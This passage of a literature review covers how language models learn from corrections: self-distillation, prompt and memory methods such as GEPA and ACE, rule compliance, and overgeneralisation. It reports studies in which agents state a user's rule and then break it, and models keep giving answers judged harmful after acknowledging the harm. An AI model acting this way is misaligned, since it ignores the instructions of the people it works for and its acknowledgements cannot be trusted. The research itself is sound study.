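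*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) cites another possible explanation, that the student learns an average of many self-teachers. For example, the solution to one problem might use substitution and the solution to the next might use factorising. The student can't see either solution, so it learns a mixture that may suit neither problem. *MASS* (2026) describes the failure as over-specialising in the reasoning patterns in the training material. These explanations and Kim and colleagues' could all be partly right.

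### Critiques and worked solutions

In Kim and colleagues' main experiments, the self-teacher saw a correct solution rather than a comment on the student's mistake. The difference matters for language feedback because a comment such as "check the sign in the third step" leaves the model to work out most of the solution, so a self-teacher that reads it still needs to reason carefully.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation methods, makes a similar argument. It reports relative performance losses of up to 17% in models that reason at length, and attributes them to the kind of privileged information used rather than to self-distillation itself. It argues that information is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this. SDPO did less damage when they removed the reasoning from the solution and left only its final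 write-up, though the model still did worse on new problems than it had before training.

The MulFeRL comparison provides some indirect evidence. When SDPO used GPT-4o's comments on maths problems, both models did about as well as with GRPO and much better than before training. But Li and colleagues reported results from the checkpoint that did best in validation for each method, which could hide a later collapse. They also used different models and problems from Kim and colleagues. A direct test would train the same model on the same maths problems, once with critiques and once with solutions, and evaluate both versions on new problems.

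### Dropping the self-teacher once the model succeeds

Several newer methods keep self-distillation for problems where scores provide no information. *I-SDPO* (2026) uses the self-teacher for a problem only while all the model's attempts fail, and switches to GRPO once one succeeds. *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing* (2026) chooses for each attempt, applying GRPO to correct answers and SDPO to incorrect ones. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) uses both signals together and gradually reduces the weight of self-distillation. It beat GRPO on all six benchmarks tested.

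I-SDPO is based on the idea that the self-teacher's guidance is detailed but biased. While the model never succeeds, biased guidance is better than none. Once it starts succeeding, the scores show what works, and continuing to imitate the self-teacher can hold the model back. This agrees with the theory of Xu and colleagues, in which comments have the largest advantage on problems that an agent almost never solves by trial and error. MulFeRL likewise collects comments only when every attempt fails.

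### How large the advantage is

The papers all report that SDPO beats GRPO on programming and science questions with Qwen3-8B, but by different margins. The science figures below are averages over biology, chemistry, materials science and physics.

| Test | Paper | GRPO | SDPO | SDPO's lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench | Hübotter and colleagues | 41.2% | 48.8% | 7.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | Li and colleagues (VPD) | 45.6% | 47.3% | 1.7 |
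| Science | Hübotter and colleagues | 71.1% | 72.9% | 1.9 |
| Science | Li and colleagues (VPD) | 73.1% | 74.4% | 1.3 |
| Science | *I-SDPO* | 56.7% | 65.7% | 9.1 |

The two papers report similar LiveCodeBench scores for SDPO and disagree mostly about GRPO's. On science, GRPO's scores differ by up to 16 points for the same model and benchmark. The papers may have used different training budgets and settings, and a method that learns faster will look better if training stops early. A developer who already has a well-tuned GRPO might therefore gain only one or two points on these tests by switching to SDPO.

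## The view that corrections can stay as text

Most users of a commercial model can't train its weights, but they can save a correction as text and have their software add it to the model's prompt in later tasks.

Supporters of keeping corrections as text often prefer it even when training is possible. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that people can understand the text, add new knowledge to it while a system is running, and share it between models. They also expect it to cost less than training. An expert can delete an outdated or incorrect entry, whereas removing a single lesson from a model's weights is very difficult.

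The evidence supports the claims that keeping corrections as text is cheaper than training and works with commercial models. Saved text has improved performance on new tasks, sometimes by more than training did and with far fewer attempts. The main weakness is that models often don't follow a saved correction even when it is in the prompt. Deleting a bad note also doesn't always undo its effects.

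### One lesson from start to finish

*COUNTERMEM* includes a good example of a lesson. A model has to find everybody in a database who is at least 18. Its query uses the condition "age > 18", which leaves out people who are exactly 18. A memory system can turn this mistake into a lasting correction as follows:

1. Write the lesson. The system tries "age >= 18" on the same database, confirms that the result is better, and notes what changed.
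2. Store it. The record contains both conditions, their results, and a requirement that the new request must include the boundary value.
3. Retrieve it. When a later request contains "at least", the model uses the record to correct its draft query before running it. If the request is for people strictly above 18, the system should leave the record out.
4. Revise or delete it. Suppose the note had said only "use >= for ages". The agent would get the "strictly above 18" request wrong, and should then add the missing condition. If the database later replaces ages with dates of birth, the agent should delete the note.

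(*COUNTERMEM* doesn't change its records during testing, so the last step is my own extension of the example.)

### Reflexion

The best-known early version of this approach is *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, March 2023). An agent attempted a task, found out whether it had succeeded, and wrote a short reflection on any failure. It then started the same task again with up to three of its latest reflections in the prompt.

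In one ALFWorld room, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It took the mug from desk 1, which also had a lamp on it. It then went to desk 2, wrongly concluded that a lamp was there, and failed to switch it on. In its reflection, it wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On its second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and completed the task.

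The reflection was wrong about the cause, since the model also took the mug first in the successful attempt. The useful part was the lamp's location, but that applies only to one room, so the note could be misleading in the next.

The agent completed 130 of 134 ALFWorld tasks over 12 rounds, and Shinn and colleagues report a gain of 22 percentage points over strong baselines. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, GPT-4 solved 91% with reflections and 80% without.

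The reflections helped only when the agent had a fairly reliable way of judging its work. On 50 hard Rust programming problems, GPT-4 solved 60% without tests or reflections and 68% when it wrote both. It still solved 60% with tests alone, but only 52% with reflections alone, because without tests it couldn't tell when a program was already right and kept making harmful edits. On another set of Python problems, 16% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong, and Reflexion did slightly worse than plain GPT-4.

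These experiments measured retries of the same task, so they don't show whether the lessons carry over to new ones. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) tested this with newer models and tasks the agents hadn't practised on. Across three models and three benchmarks, Reflexion averaged 52.9%, compared with 40.6% for an agent without memory. The gains were largest in ALFWorld. They were between 7 and 12 points in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the original Reflexion agent had shown no improvement after four rounds.

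### How GEPA rewrites prompts

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, store the lessons in the task instructions. Their algorithm improves a program that calls a language model one or more times, with a separate prompt for each call. It repeats these steps:

1. Pick one version of the program and run it on a few training problems.
2. Collect the scores, the model's reasoning and any text produced by the evaluation, such as compiler errors.
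3. Have a language model read this material, work out what went wrong and rewrite one of the prompts.
4. Run the new version on the same problems. If it scores higher, add it to the pool and test it on a separate set of validation problems.

The "Pareto" in GEPA's full name, Genetic-Pareto, refers to how the algorithm picks a version in step 1. Suppose version A solves problems 1 to 6 and version B solves only 7 and 8. GEPA sometimes continues from B, even though A solves more problems, because B's prompt may contain a lesson that A's lacks. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, GEPA gained 12.4 points this way, compared with 6.1 when it always continued from the best version.

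Agrawal and colleagues also compared GEPA with training the weights by GRPO, which made 24,000 attempts on each task.

| Task (Qwen3-8B) | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
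| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The paper's headline claim is that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer attempts, but that figure counts only the 678 attempts GEPA made on IFBench before it found its best prompt. Counting all its attempts, GEPA used about six times fewer on average, which is still a large reduction.

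More than 90% of GEPA's net lead comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. One of the original HotpotQA prompts was a single line asking for a search query. GEPA expanded it into a page of advice, which included searching for the wider region if the first search had found only the population of a small parish. Some of the gain may therefore come from explaining the task properly. Starting the comparison from well-written prompts would show how much. GRPO's lead on AIME fits this explanation, since instructions can't easily supply mathematical skill.

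GEPA also uses scores to decide which prompts to keep, so it isn't learning from language alone. But it works with closed models, and it raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average on the same tasks from 53.0 to 65.2, while the optimizer from the Trace library reached 56.3. Prompts that GEPA had developed entirely with Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0 when reused unchanged. This is good evidence that lessons in text can transfer between models.

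### Why rewriting loses detail

Rewriting becomes risky when the notes are long. Zhang and colleagues studied Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method in which the model rewrites all its notes as it goes. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. After 60 steps, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model reduced them to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it achieved without any notes.

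Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. A model that has to rewrite a long text tends to shorten it. Each rewrite starts from the previous one, so a detail the model drops is lost unless the agent learns it again.

Agentic Context Engineering (ACE) keeps a "playbook" of separate entries, each with an identifier and counts of how often it helped or did harm. The same language model plays three roles. The Generator attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or misleading. The Reflector reads the attempt and extracts lessons from it. The Curator turns these lessons into a few new or corrected entries. Ordinary code then merges them into the playbook and removes near-duplicates. The model never rewrites the whole playbook.

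ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average score on AppWorld from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA reached 46.4%. ACE needed 357 attempts to build the playbook, compared with 1,434 for GEPA. Without the correct answers, ACE still reached 57.2% by learning from signals such as whether its code ran. On two tests of financial analysis, the average rose from 69.1% to 81.9% when the Reflector was given the correct answers.

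On one of the financial tests, an agent that updated its playbook as it worked, without seeing correct answers, scored 67.3%, while the model alone scored 70.7%. A wrong financial label doesn't produce an error message, so the Reflector had little to base its lessons on.

A long playbook costs less than its length suggests, because providers can reuse the processing of text that appears in every prompt. In a test with GPT-5.1, this reduced the cost of input by 82.6%. But Zhang and colleagues think short instructions often suit tasks like HotpotQA, and Agrawal and colleagues count the shortness of GEPA's prompts as an advantage. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a system that also learns how to organise its notes. These notes ranged from 1,500 to 86,000 tokens depending on the task, and the system needed 4.8 times fewer attempts than ACE to reach a higher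 training accuracy.

### Keeping the record instead of the lesson

A stored lesson can still be wrong. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports that agents that keep turning their attempts into general lessons may improve briefly and then get worse, sometimes doing worse than an agent with no memory. This happened even when the correct solution was available at every update, so the problem was how the model wrote its lessons. The same attempts could also produce quite different lessons depending on the order of the updates.

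Wang and colleagues therefore store only the attempts and their outcomes. Before a new task, their agent retrieves a few similar attempts and either reads them directly or uses them to write advice, which it discards after the task.

This method averaged 59.9% across the three models and three benchmarks, compared with 53.5% for retrieving past attempts alone and 49.0% for retrieving stored lessons. Wang and colleagues also ran a version that wrote the same kind of advice but saved it for later tasks. With that version, success in ALFWorld fell from 54.7% to 26.7% for Llama 4 Scout, but only from 96.0% to 92.7% for the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next.

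I find this fairly convincing for lessons an agent infers from its own attempts. It applies less clearly to a user's correction, which is already a rule when the agent receives it, and one the user presumably expects the agent to keep.

### Whether agents obey saved corrections

In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow such rules. They took corrections from one person's coding sessions, removed the preferences from 19 related tasks, and checked whether six models still followed them. The table shows the average share of 29 checks that the models passed.

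| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
| --- | --- |
| No saved preferences | 31.6% |
| Memories retrieved by Mem0, a general memory system | 42.5% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules, as text | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, with conditions and automatic checks | 70.1% |

Even with every rule in the prompt, the agents broke 45% of the preferences. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then didn't follow it, much like the models that acknowledged a correction and gave the same wrong answer again.

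The TellOnce system deals with this by turning a correction into a rule and, where possible, a check. For "clean temporary files before finishing", the software could look for leftover files and send the work back if it finds any. Before using a check, the system tests it on cases that follow the rule, cases that break it and cases where it doesn't apply.

In a larger experiment, simulated users corrected the agents during a learning phase and then stopped. On ClawArena, a benchmark for agents working with changing information, GPT-5.6 Sol without memory violated at least one preference in every round. Giving the model TellOnce's relevant rules as text reduced this to 55.5% of rounds, and adding checks reduced it to 39.2%. On travel planning, the text alone reduced violations to 14.1%, and the checks made little further difference.

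*MemoryBench* (2025) found that people had difficulty telling simulated comments from human ones, though real users may comment less consistently.

Vahdat and Vaezipoor (2026), in *Decision Context*, report much higher compliance. They gave an agent corrections while it worked on one company, then tested it on another. Across 71 scenarios, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 10% without memory, 55% with passages retrieved from earlier conversations, and 95% with their full system. That system rewrites corrections as short commands and adds each one to the prompt at the point where it applies. The same team built the system, the test and the marking criteria, so the system would probably score lower in other settings.

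They also tried adding a one-sentence reason to each command. Compliance stayed the same or fell slightly, and they suggest that a model given the reason sometimes overrides the command. This is awkward for anyone who wants a model to understand a correction as well as obey it.

### What can go wrong with the notes

Many memory systems retrieve notes by searching for text similar to the current request. This works badly for a rule such as "include USD next to amounts", because a request for a report on Beta Inc. doesn't resemble the rule. In Vahdat and Vaezipoor's scenarios with 50 or 100 corrections, simple retrieval scored 0%. Their full system avoids the problem by always including formatting rules.

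Notes can also contradict each other, for example if two colleagues want different measures of revenue. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system follows the preference of whoever is asking, or the majority's if that person hasn't expressed one. If there is no majority, it applies neither rule.

Outdated notes are harder to detect because the agent may never have been told they are wrong. If a user moves to another city, the agent should also question its note about the user's gym. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicted with an old memory. The models struggled to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories, and often accepted outdated assumptions in a question.

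An update may also fix only part of a note. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's memory recorded that it was in the bathroom with a pot containing an unknown substance, when it was in the kitchen with an empty pot. The agent corrected the room but not the pot, and after a later update the room was wrong again.

These problems weaken the claim that text is easy to correct. Deleting a wrong lesson doesn't delete the records of what the agent did while following it, and the agent may infer the same lesson from those records. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction. Their evidence is an association between earlier and later lessons, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Their method also keeps such records, so it could have the same problem.

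Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested how saving a user's claim affects an agent's later conversations. Agents relied on the claim in 68.1% of later conversations if they had saved it and in 35.6% if they hadn't. Saving the claim may not explain the whole difference, because agents may be more likely to save claims they already accept. In 38.8% of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user did.

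Editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, which supports the case for readable memory, but the improvement was small. With MiniMax-M3, editing reduced failures from 36.3% to 30.3% in one agent framework and from 37.9% to 31.6% in another. That model had saved the claim in fewer than a quarter of runs, so editing notes couldn't have prevented most of its failures. The choice of model matters more, since GPT-5.5 failed in 70.8% and 53.5% of runs in the two frameworks, while the newer GPT-6 Sol failed in 15.2% and 12.7%.

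## Whether a correction lasts and applies where it should

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who tells an assistant, "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." This correction can fail in persistence, if the assistant uses emojis again in tomorrow's email to the boss; in reach, if it leaves them out of emails but puts them in a report for the boss; or in scope, if it also stops using them in birthday messages to the user's friends. Researchers can measure each failure but have rarely measured all three in one experiment, so most of the comparisons below answer only part of the question.

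### Inside a conversation and after it

What a model learns in context is lost when the conversation ends. *The Domestic Unprotected Zone* (2026) reports a test of four models that rarely refused requests and had given 6,377 answers the researchers considered harmful. When the researchers criticised these answers, the models acknowledged the harm every time. In new conversations later that day and a week later, they still answered at least 99% of the same prompts. This is to be expected, since the models kept nothing between conversations.

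Even within a conversation, a correction may not fully replace the assistant's earlier assumption. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, describe an assistant that helps with a memo for "tomorrow's review" and assumes the review is a board meeting. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a software release failed. The assistant adds the causes of the failure but keeps the reassuring tone of a board paper.

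One study gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash the same information in different orders. Pro succeeded on 50.0% of tasks when the clarification came before the ambiguous request and 42.8% when it came after. For Flash, the figures were 55.4% and 45.7%. Traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as strong in code as in writing, probably because an early assumption can determine the structure of a whole program. Telling the model to discard its old interpretation reduced these traces. Gemini 2.5 Pro marked all the answers, including its own. Newer models may do better.

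*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a conversation about chakras shifted a model's internal representations. A final exchange, in which the model criticised its own replies, reversed only part of the shift.

Updating a model's weights can carry a correction into new conversations without a reminder. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) applied SDPO, the self-distillation method, to ordinary conversations, using the user's next message as feedback. In one experiment, a simulated user wanted short, casual summaries suitable for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% after 200.

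The trained model did at least as well as the original model did with a full description of the user in its prompt. This is a fairly direct comparison between training and saved text. However, another language model played both the user and the judge. This user wanted the same style every time, so the experiment couldn't show whether the trained model had started writing casually for everybody.

### Putting the feedback on one problem into the weights

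Hübotter and colleagues tested whether weights can make better use of a lot of feedback than a prompt can. They gave Qwen3-8B one programming question at a time and counted its attempts until a program passed the tests. On the nine hardest questions, 64 independent attempts had less than a 3% chance of including a correct program. They compared three methods:

- **Best-of-k sampling:** the model makes k independent attempts and receives no feedback.
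- **Multi-turn conversation:** the prompt contains the feedback on earlier attempts, such as error messages. It leaves out the attempts themselves, because including them made the results worse. Once the prompt reaches 32,000 tokens, the software drops the oldest feedback.
- **SDPO:** the model makes 16 attempts, training moves the feedback on them into the weights, and the model tries again with only the question in its prompt.

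The table shows how often each method had found a solution after 2,750 attempts.

| Method | Nine very hard questions | 19 hard questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-k sampling | 41.5% | 72.3% |
| Multi-turn conversation | 35.6% | 68.4% |
| SDPO | 53.2% | 78% |

The paper's headline claim that SDPO needs three times fewer attempts refers to reaching a 22% chance of finding a solution on the very hard questions. On the hard questions, SDPO reached a 67% chance with about 2.4 times fewer attempts.

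SDPO's saving comes from learning before the first success. It makes small changes to the model after each batch of attempts, and these add up. With independent sampling, the thousandth attempt is no more likely to succeed than the first. After a single reading of the feedback in its prompt, the untrained model had a success rate below 1% on almost every question and never succeeded on 78% of them.

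The conversation method did slightly worse than independent attempts, even though it had the feedback. On the very hard questions, its prompt filled up after about 1,000 attempts on average, which may explain why it gained little after that.

There were only nine very hard questions, so SDPO's 12-point lead over independent sampling amounts to about one question. SDPO did solve one question that neither of the other methods could, on its 321st attempt. The comparison also counts attempts rather than computation, and SDPO has to train the model as well as run it. Hübotter and colleagues didn't test whether the model had become better at other questions, so the experiment is evidence only about using feedback on a single problem.

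### Reaching cases that nobody mentioned

If a user corrects an assistant by telling it that Anna now reports to Ben, the assistant should be able to answer "Who reports to Ben?" as well as "Who does Anna report to?" In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues tested this kind of inference. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash made-up facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of examples.

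One test gave a model sentences about fictional celebrities, each starting with the name and followed by a description, and then asked it to pick the right name for a description. With all the sentences in its prompt, the model was right almost every time. After fine-tuning on them instead, it was almost always wrong, because it chose names that had come at the end of sentences in training. It had learned which words followed which, but couldn't use the facts in the other direction.

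The prompt's advantage over fine-tuning was smaller in other tests. In one, the model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to infer that glon are less dangerous than femp. Another used a large network of related facts about 110 categories of animals and objects, with invented words in place of the real ones. After fine-tuning alone, the model got some reversals right, perhaps because other facts in the network supported them. It did poorly with either method when it knew only which larger group a category belonged to and had to infer the category's properties from that.

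Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the facts, which they added to the training data. Fine-tuning on this larger set often did better than putting the original facts in the prompt. The weights can therefore store a fact in a form the model can use flexibly, but a developer may first have to use computation to work out the fact's consequences.

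These were facts rather than comments on a model's mistakes, and the experiments used only one model, from 2024. The comparison also slightly disadvantaged the prompt on the largest sets. Long prompts confused the model, so the researchers included only one in eight of the documents. The documents repeated some information, but leaving most of them out could still have removed something useful.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, narrowed the gap with Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT). It works much like SDPO, except that the self-teacher sees a demonstration or a source text instead of feedback. They used articles to teach Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about natural disasters from 2025, which happened after its original training. Some test questions asked directly for facts in the articles, while others were indirect, such as which countries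 needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Further training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

SDFT did almost as well as a model that was always given the right article in its prompt. Real retrieval systems sometimes pick the wrong article, so they would probably have done worse than that model. Together with Lampinen and colleagues' results, this suggests that corrections fail to apply everywhere they should because of ordinary fine-tuning, not because they are stored in weights.

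### Keeping a correction out of other cases

Stephan and colleagues studied the opposite error, which they call overgeneralisation. They collected 100 comments that should apply only in some situations, writing half themselves and taking the other half from GPT-4. One comment told the model to answer specific Python programming questions with code alone. The model should still explain relativity in words, and it should answer normally when asked whether Python or Julia is more popular for language processing, even though that question mentions Python.

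Their method, Contextualized Critiques with Constrained Preference Optimization (C3PO), turns one comment into a training set:

1. GPT-4 lists kinds of request to which the comment could apply and writes examples.
2. The model answers these requests, then revises its answers to follow the comment.
3. GPT-4 writes "near-scope" requests, which look similar but shouldn't trigger the comment. The researchers add unrelated requests from an existing collection.
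4. The model answers the near-scope and unrelated requests as it normally would.
5. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers where the comment applies and to keep its normal answers elsewhere.

The loss has one part for each kind of request:

L = L_DPO(in scope) + λ₁ L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ L_SFT(near scope).

L_DPO is the loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the revised answers more likely relative to the originals. L_SFT is the ordinary loss for imitating an answer, applied here to the model's own normal answers. The two λ values set how strongly training protects existing behaviour.

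The table shows average results for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. The first score is how much better the model followed the comment where it applied, compared with the original model. The second is how much its behaviour changed where the comment didn't apply, so lower is better. The overall score is the average of the first score and one minus the second.

| Method | Follows the comment | Changes elsewhere | Overall |
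| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comment in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| The same, after reasoning about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Imitating revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| The same, plus normal answers to other requests | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| DPO on revised answers alone | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.71 |

A model that ignored every comment and answered as before would score 0.50 overall. Putting the comment in the prompt scored only slightly higher, even with an instruction to apply it selectively, and DPO alone scored lower. The model trained with C3PO followed the comments somewhat less than the prompted model did, but its answers changed much less where the comments didn't apply.

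The second score probably overstates the problem. It counts changes in either direction, so random differences between two answers also raise it. Mistral-7B is also a small model from 2023, and a current model would presumably be better at recognising that a rule about emails to a boss doesn't apply to a poem. In the TellOnce experiments, newer agents often had the opposite problem and broke rules that did apply. The more durable finding is that training needs examples of where a comment doesn't apply, because without them it does little to teach the model when to leave its behaviour unchanged.

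Stephan and colleagues also tested combining corrections. They trained a separate LoRA adapter for each correction, which is a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. Across ten pairs of corrections, adding the two adapters together worked about as well as using each separately. This is encouraging, but a regular user might make hundreds of corrections, some of which would conflict.

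### Deciding which comments should change the weights

C3PO starts from a comment that somebody has already written as a general rule. Ordinary users mix corrections, preferences and new requests in one message. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, therefore split each message into parts and give each part one of three labels:

- **Fix:** something that any good answer to the original request needed, such as a correct fact or a length limit that the user had set.
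- **Spec:** an optional refinement, such as explaining the idea with a kitchen analogy.
- **Null:** anything that provides no reliable lesson about the original request, such as asking for an unrelated poem.

By this account, only a minority of comments should change a model's default behaviour. Qwen3-8B labelled 19.4% of the parts of real users' comments as Fix, 42.9% as Spec and 37.7% as Null.

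The SLIFT system trains two LoRA adapters, the Generalist and the Specialist. The Generalist learns from the Fix parts by self-distillation and writes a normal answer. The Specialist reads the request and that answer and decides whether an optional refinement would help. If so, it writes a short instruction, which the Generalist uses to revise the answer once. The Specialist's training includes examples where the right decision is to leave the answer alone.

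Li and colleagues compared SLIFT with other ways of using the same logs of simulated feedback. The table shows average scores on new tasks from MemoryBench (higher is better).

| Method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral 3 14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| Best search of past conversations | 49.0 | 49.6 |
| Best of four memory systems | 47.5 | 48.1 |
| SDPO on whole messages | 49.6 | 48.7 |
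| SLIFT without the Specialist | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Full SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Neither searching old conversations nor using a memory system improved on the original models. Saved text gave better results in methods such as ACE and GEPA, but those methods developed instructions for one kind of task at a time, while these systems had to find something useful among conversations on many subjects. Training with SDPO on whole messages hardly helped either, so storing a correction in the weights was not enough by itself.

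Separating the labels helped. With Ministral, training the Spec parts into default behaviour gave a score of 51.1, about the same as discarding them. An optional preference therefore seems useful only if the model can decide when to apply it. More direct evidence about scope comes from removing the examples of leaving an answer alone, which lowered the score on IFEval, a test of exact instructions, from 69.7% to 57.6%. The Specialist had apparently begun trying to improve answers that already met the requirements.

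Real feedback was less useful than simulated feedback. The first comment on a task was relevant, specific and clear enough to act on in 97.0% of cases in the simulated logs and 50.4% in the real ones. With real feedback, the full system raised Ministral's IFEval score by about four points and left its general knowledge almost unchanged. This is a useful gain, but these results measure average quality, and Li and colleagues didn't directly count how often a preference appeared where it shouldn't.

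SDPO may filter out some irrelevant messages without labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example in which a user asks for an email to a teammate and then for the product of 27 and 4. The second message hardly changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so training on it has little effect on the model. But when a user asks for a more formal version, SDPO makes informal words in the email less likely. It has no separate step for deciding whether the user wants every work email to be formal or just that one.

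### What the model forgets

Changing a model's weights for one purpose can damage its other abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on three skills, one after another: answering chemistry questions, using software tools and reasoning about medicine. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model got worse at each skill once training moved on to the next. With SDFT, it learned each new skill and kept the earlier ones. It also kept most of its general abilities, though the researchers acknowledge some loss.

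They attribute this to training the student on its own answers. Ordinary fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce somebody else's text, including features unrelated to the new skill. The self-teacher's answers are closer to what the model would have written. On the tool task, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 for the self-teacher and 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

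SDFT also avoided harming Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length. The medical training data contained no worked reasoning, and ordinary fine-tuning on it reduced the model's accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT instead raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened answers by only about 9%. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, however, self-distillation made answers much shorter and damaged performance in maths. The two papers used different tasks and models, so developers can't assume that self-distillation is safe for reasoning in general.

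SDFT needed about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and took four times as long. The student also sometimes began its answers with "Based on the text..." when it had been given no text, because it had copied the phrase from a self-teacher that had been given one. Ignoring the first few tokens of each answer during training mostly prevented this.

Hübotter and colleagues found that training a model on programming with SDPO lowered its average score on four other tests from 43.5 to 42.4, while GRPO lowered it to 41.8. They conclude that such methods avoid catastrophic forgetting. That seems fair for one round of training, but the creative writing score fell from 13.7 to 11.1, and small losses could accumulate if a model kept learning from its users.

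Kleine Buening and colleagues tested a somewhat longer sequence, training Qwen3-8B on three compatible preferences in turn, with 500 interactions for each. The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. How far each update should move the model is still an open question. *iSDFT* (2026) describes ordinary SDFT as the choice with maximum plasticity, because SDFT treats the self-teacher's behaviour as the complete solution rather than just a direction to move in.

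### Undoing a correction, and an overall comparison

Users also change their minds. When Kleine Buening and colleagues reversed a simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, SDPO quickly reversed the model's behaviour. Changing behaviour this way requires new feedback and more training, whereas somebody can edit a saved note directly. But editing doesn't always remove a claim. After Mao and colleagues spent two turns correcting an agent's notes, about three-quarters of the saved claims remained. A single strong instruction before the agent saved anything reduced later failures about as much as the two turns of correction.

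LoRA adapters might combine some of the advantages of both. If each correction had its own adapter, a developer could remove one and leave the others in place. Stephan and colleagues' results with pairs make this plausible, but they didn't test removal.

The table compares the three kinds of updating. T marks statements that rest on experiments, and R marks those that follow only from how the method works.

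| | In-context updating | Stored-text updating | Weight-based updating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persistence | Ends with the conversation (T) | Lasts while the system keeps the note (R), but works only if the system finds it and the model follows it (T) | Continues without a reminder (T); nobody has shown for how long in everyday use |
| Reach | Good for inferences from facts in the prompt (T) | Can help on new tasks (T), but general memory systems may not (T) | Often narrow with ordinary fine-tuning; wider with added inferences or self-distillation (T) |
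| Scope | Spread to other requests in a small 2023 model (T) | Familiar-looking tasks can trigger the wrong note (T) | Spreads unless training includes cases where the correction doesn't apply (T) |
| Side effects | Old interpretations can leave traces in later answers (T) | Wrong or outdated notes can mislead later tasks (T) | Can weaken other abilities; self-distillation reduces this in some tasks but not in all (T) |
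| Cost | A longer prompt for the rest of the conversation (R) | Extra text to process, and often a search, for each task (R) | Training for each update (T), then little or no extra cost per request with most methods (R) |
| Reversibility | A new conversation removes it (T); a later comment may do so only partly (T) | People can edit or delete notes (R), but some effects remain (T) | New feedback can reverse a preference (T); removing a separate adapter should also work (R) |

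## What happens when the critique is wrong

In an experiment from *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one language model reviewed another's answers to maths problems. The solver correctly answered 17 to a question about circles through sets of three points. The reviewer objected that some of the circles must coincide, citing a theorem about triangles, and the solver changed its answer to 7.

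A test that measured only a model's willingness to change would count accepting a wrong critique as good use of feedback. In most of the experiments so far, the critic is right, so accepting every comment works well. If the critic is often wrong, accepting every comment can leave a model worse off than having no feedback.

### When criticism costs more than it gains

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a critic then challenges every answer without giving reasons. The model corrects 40% of its 30 wrong answers, which gains 12. If it also abandons 10% of its right answers, it loses 7 and ends with 75. If it abandons 20%, it loses 14 and ends with 68. Its score falls below the original 70 once it abandons more than about 17% of its right answers.

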